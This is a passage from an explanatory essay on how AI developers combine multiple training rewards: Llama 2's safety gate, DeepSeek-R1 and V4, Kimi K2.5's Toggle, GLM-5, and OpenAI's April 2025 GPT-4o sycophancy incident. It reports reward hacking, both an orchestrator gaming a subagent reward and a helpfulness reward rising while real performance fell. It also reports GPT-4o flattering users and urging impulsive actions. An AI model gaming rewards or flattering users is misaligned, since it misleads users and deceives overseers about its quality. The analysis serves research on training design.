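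AMRP also helped when models answered questions with citations, raising the average of correctness and citation quality from 59.2 to 75.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. In open-ended conversation, where a learned reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the improvement was only about half a point. The same reward model provided the training rewards and the final scores, so that test can't show whether AMRP reduces exploitation of a flawed reward model.

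Whether AMRP's mathematics result is better than the equal-weight result depends on the rule and the fallback. Equal weights produced the higher total, 226 to 200. With scores measured from 0 to 1 and a fallback of zero, they also produced the larger Nash product, 0.33 to 0.30, and only maximin clearly favors AMRP. If the fallback is the model before training, all three bargaining rules reject the equal-weight model because its accuracy fell by 18 points, while AMRP improved all three scores.

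## How deployed models combine rewards

Developers who publish reward formulas for released models mostly add the rewards together or decide, prompt by prompt, which reward counts.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), an early published example, used one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, each scoring responses from 0 to 1. Meta used only the safety score if it was below 0.15 or if the prompt had been tagged as one that might draw out unsafe answers. Otherwise, it used only the helpfulness score.

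This is a gate, because the safety score determines whether helpfulness counts at all. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Checking the threshold against labeled responses ties it to measured error rates, which a raw reward score lacks.

Meta then applied the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 back onto an unlimited scale. It whitened the results to stabilize training and keep the scores in proportion to the KL penalty. Whitening normally means giving scores a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Both steps come after the switch, so they don't put safety and helpfulness on a common scale. The table shows invented scores for four responses to an untagged prompt.

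| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used | After logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| Helpful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Safe and useless | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The first two responses differ by only 0.02 in safety, but their combined rewards differ by almost five points. Above the threshold, extra safety doesn't raise the reward, so the second response beats the third. A per-response Nash product with fallbacks of 0.15 for safety and 0 for helpfulness would score the third much higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.01 for the second. The switch also ranks the flagged response above the safe but useless one, though this can happen only when the safe response's helpfulness is below 0.15.

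### DeepSeek-R1's added rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained with GRPO. The first, R1-Zero, received the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek gave the second model, R1, a further reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards.

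If the accuracy reward is 0 or 1, a correct response never gets a lower total than a wrong one with the same format score, because the language reward is at most 1. But if all 16 responses to a problem are wrong and well formatted, only their language rewards can differ. After GRPO's normalization, having 95% target-language words in some responses and 99% in the rest has the same effect as having 0% and 100%.

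DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. During training, the model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read.

The R1 paper defines the reward for the second stage of reinforcement learning as a sum of reasoning, general and language rewards. This sum is misleading, because a reasoning prompt gets only the rule-based rewards, while a general prompt gets a reward model's score and the format reward. Each general prompt comes from either a helpfulness or a safety dataset, and only that dataset's reward model scores the responses.

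Helpfulness and safety are therefore never traded off within a single response. If the earlier prompt about serial killers were in the safety dataset, the harmless response would score higher however much the designer valued helpfulness. The weakness is that the safety model was trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, not to score a safe and useful answer above a needless refusal. The overall balance between helpfulness and safety depends partly on how many prompts come from each dataset, as it did in Anthropic's 2022 work.

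DeepSeek also used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. It had seen the helpfulness reward keep rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

### Temporary rewards and alternating rewards

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. Its reward is

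λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term measures success on the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since it otherwise tends to fall back on a single agent. The second rewards completed subtasks, because the orchestrator could otherwise collect the first reward by creating pointless subagents. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so the final policy optimizes task success alone. The auxiliary rewards influence what the model explores, whereas a bargaining solution would also take them into account in choosing the final policy.

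Gradual fading works better with Moonshot's training algorithm than it would with GRPO, because Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The effect of r_parallel therefore shrinks with λ₁, even in groups where every attempt fails. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses this reward as its main worked example, but notes that Moonshot has not published enough about the optimizer, data and ablations for others to reproduce the method.

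To reward both correctness and brevity, the same report proposes Toggle, which alternates between two rewards at regular intervals. In the budget phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. The budget comes from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, and applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, length doesn't affect the reward. The rewards for a problem with a budget are as follows.

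| Response | Budget phase | Unlimited phase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, over budget | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Correct, within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The budget phase multiplies two scores that are each 0 or 1, so their product equals their minimum. On these problems it therefore matches the per-response versions of all three bargaining rules, with fallbacks of zero. Toggle counters the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues saw under the per-response minimum by exempting hard problems and by rewarding long correct answers in the other phase. Its average rewards equal those of Li and colleagues' gated reward with λ = 1, but training may produce a different final policy because the policy changes between phases.

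Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It shortened output by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests that cover other subjects.

### Merging specialists

Some developers now train a separate specialist for each domain and merge the specialists afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. The student model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities by minimizing

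w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + w_N · KL(π ‖ π_N)

The weights typically reflect each specialist's importance. This is a weighted sum of rewards in another form. Suppose each specialist πᵢ is the exact optimum for its own reward rᵢ, with the same reference model and the same β. Substituting the exponential formula for πᵢ gives

KL(π ‖ πᵢ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[rᵢ]/β + a constant

If the weights add up to 1, minimizing DeepSeek's loss is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of expected rewards minus the usual penalty. MPO, the method of Wang, Gui and colleagues, minimizes the largest of these divergences, so it is the maximin counterpart of DeepSeek's loss.

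Real specialists are not exact optima. DeepSeek explains that the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem. The specialists then conflict only because the student uses the same parameters for every prompt. If each prompt has only one teacher, the student doesn't learn the compromise responses that MPO favors.

Other developers use similar methods. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes merging five specialist models in areas such as software engineering and web search. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on Kimi K3 describe Moonshot using distillation to merge nine specialists, divided by domain and effort level.

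DeepSeek-V4 also leaves part of the trade-off between accuracy and brevity to the user. DeepSeek trained its three reasoning modes with different length penalties. On the February 2026 HMMT mathematics competition, the larger V4 model scored 31.7% without extended reasoning, 94.0% in its high mode and 95.2% in its maximum mode. These modes resemble the portfolios of Kim and colleagues, except that the user chooses among modes of one model instead of separate policies.

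### Rubrics and missing weights

For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek-V4 no longer uses reward models that output only a number. Instead, the language model being trained judges responses using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging too. Kimi K2.5 also uses judges, which consider helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and other qualities, extending an approach from *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot varies the criteria between tasks to make any one set harder to exploit.

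If a judge weighs several criteria and returns one score, it has already made the trade-off, and a bargaining rule has no separate scores to combine. A developer could ask the judge to score each criterion separately, but would still have to check that the scores measure different qualities.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, divides the goals of its general training into correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. It calls correctness a prerequisite for the others, which suggests a gate. But it also describes "blending" rewards from fixed rules, learned reward models and language model judges, which suggests a sum. Its account of the reward system gives no formula or weights. A charming but factually wrong answer would get no reward under a strict gate, but under an equally weighted sum its charm could make up for the error.

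GLM-5's final stage uses distillation to recover skills that the model lost as Zhipu trained it for one goal after another. Earlier versions of the model act as teachers. Zhipu mixed their prompts "in appropriate proportions", which the paper doesn't specify. Those proportions affect the balance between the goals, as reward weights would.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were trained with criteria of this kind, but that developers often document them only partially. Apart from Toggle's budget phase, none of the formulas above for Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 is a Nash product, maximin or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Some released models could still use one of these rules, since a developer could do so without publishing the formula.

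### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions in ways OpenAI had not intended. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI had posted a few days earlier.

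The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy further. Memory also made it worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

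OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no release test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

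Adding a new reward can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 1. If a new reward based on user ratings adds 0 to the honest answer and 1.5 to the flattering one, the flattering answer now has the higher total, 2.5 to 2.

If the previous model's scores had been the fallback, any of the three bargaining rules, applied at policy level, would have rejected an update that lowered the average primary score. But OpenAI doesn't say whether that score fell. If it stayed level while sycophancy rose, the fallback would have offered no protection. It is also unclear how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without user ratings.

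In its first post, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the later post, which focused on the release process, OpenAI said it planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests with users look good.
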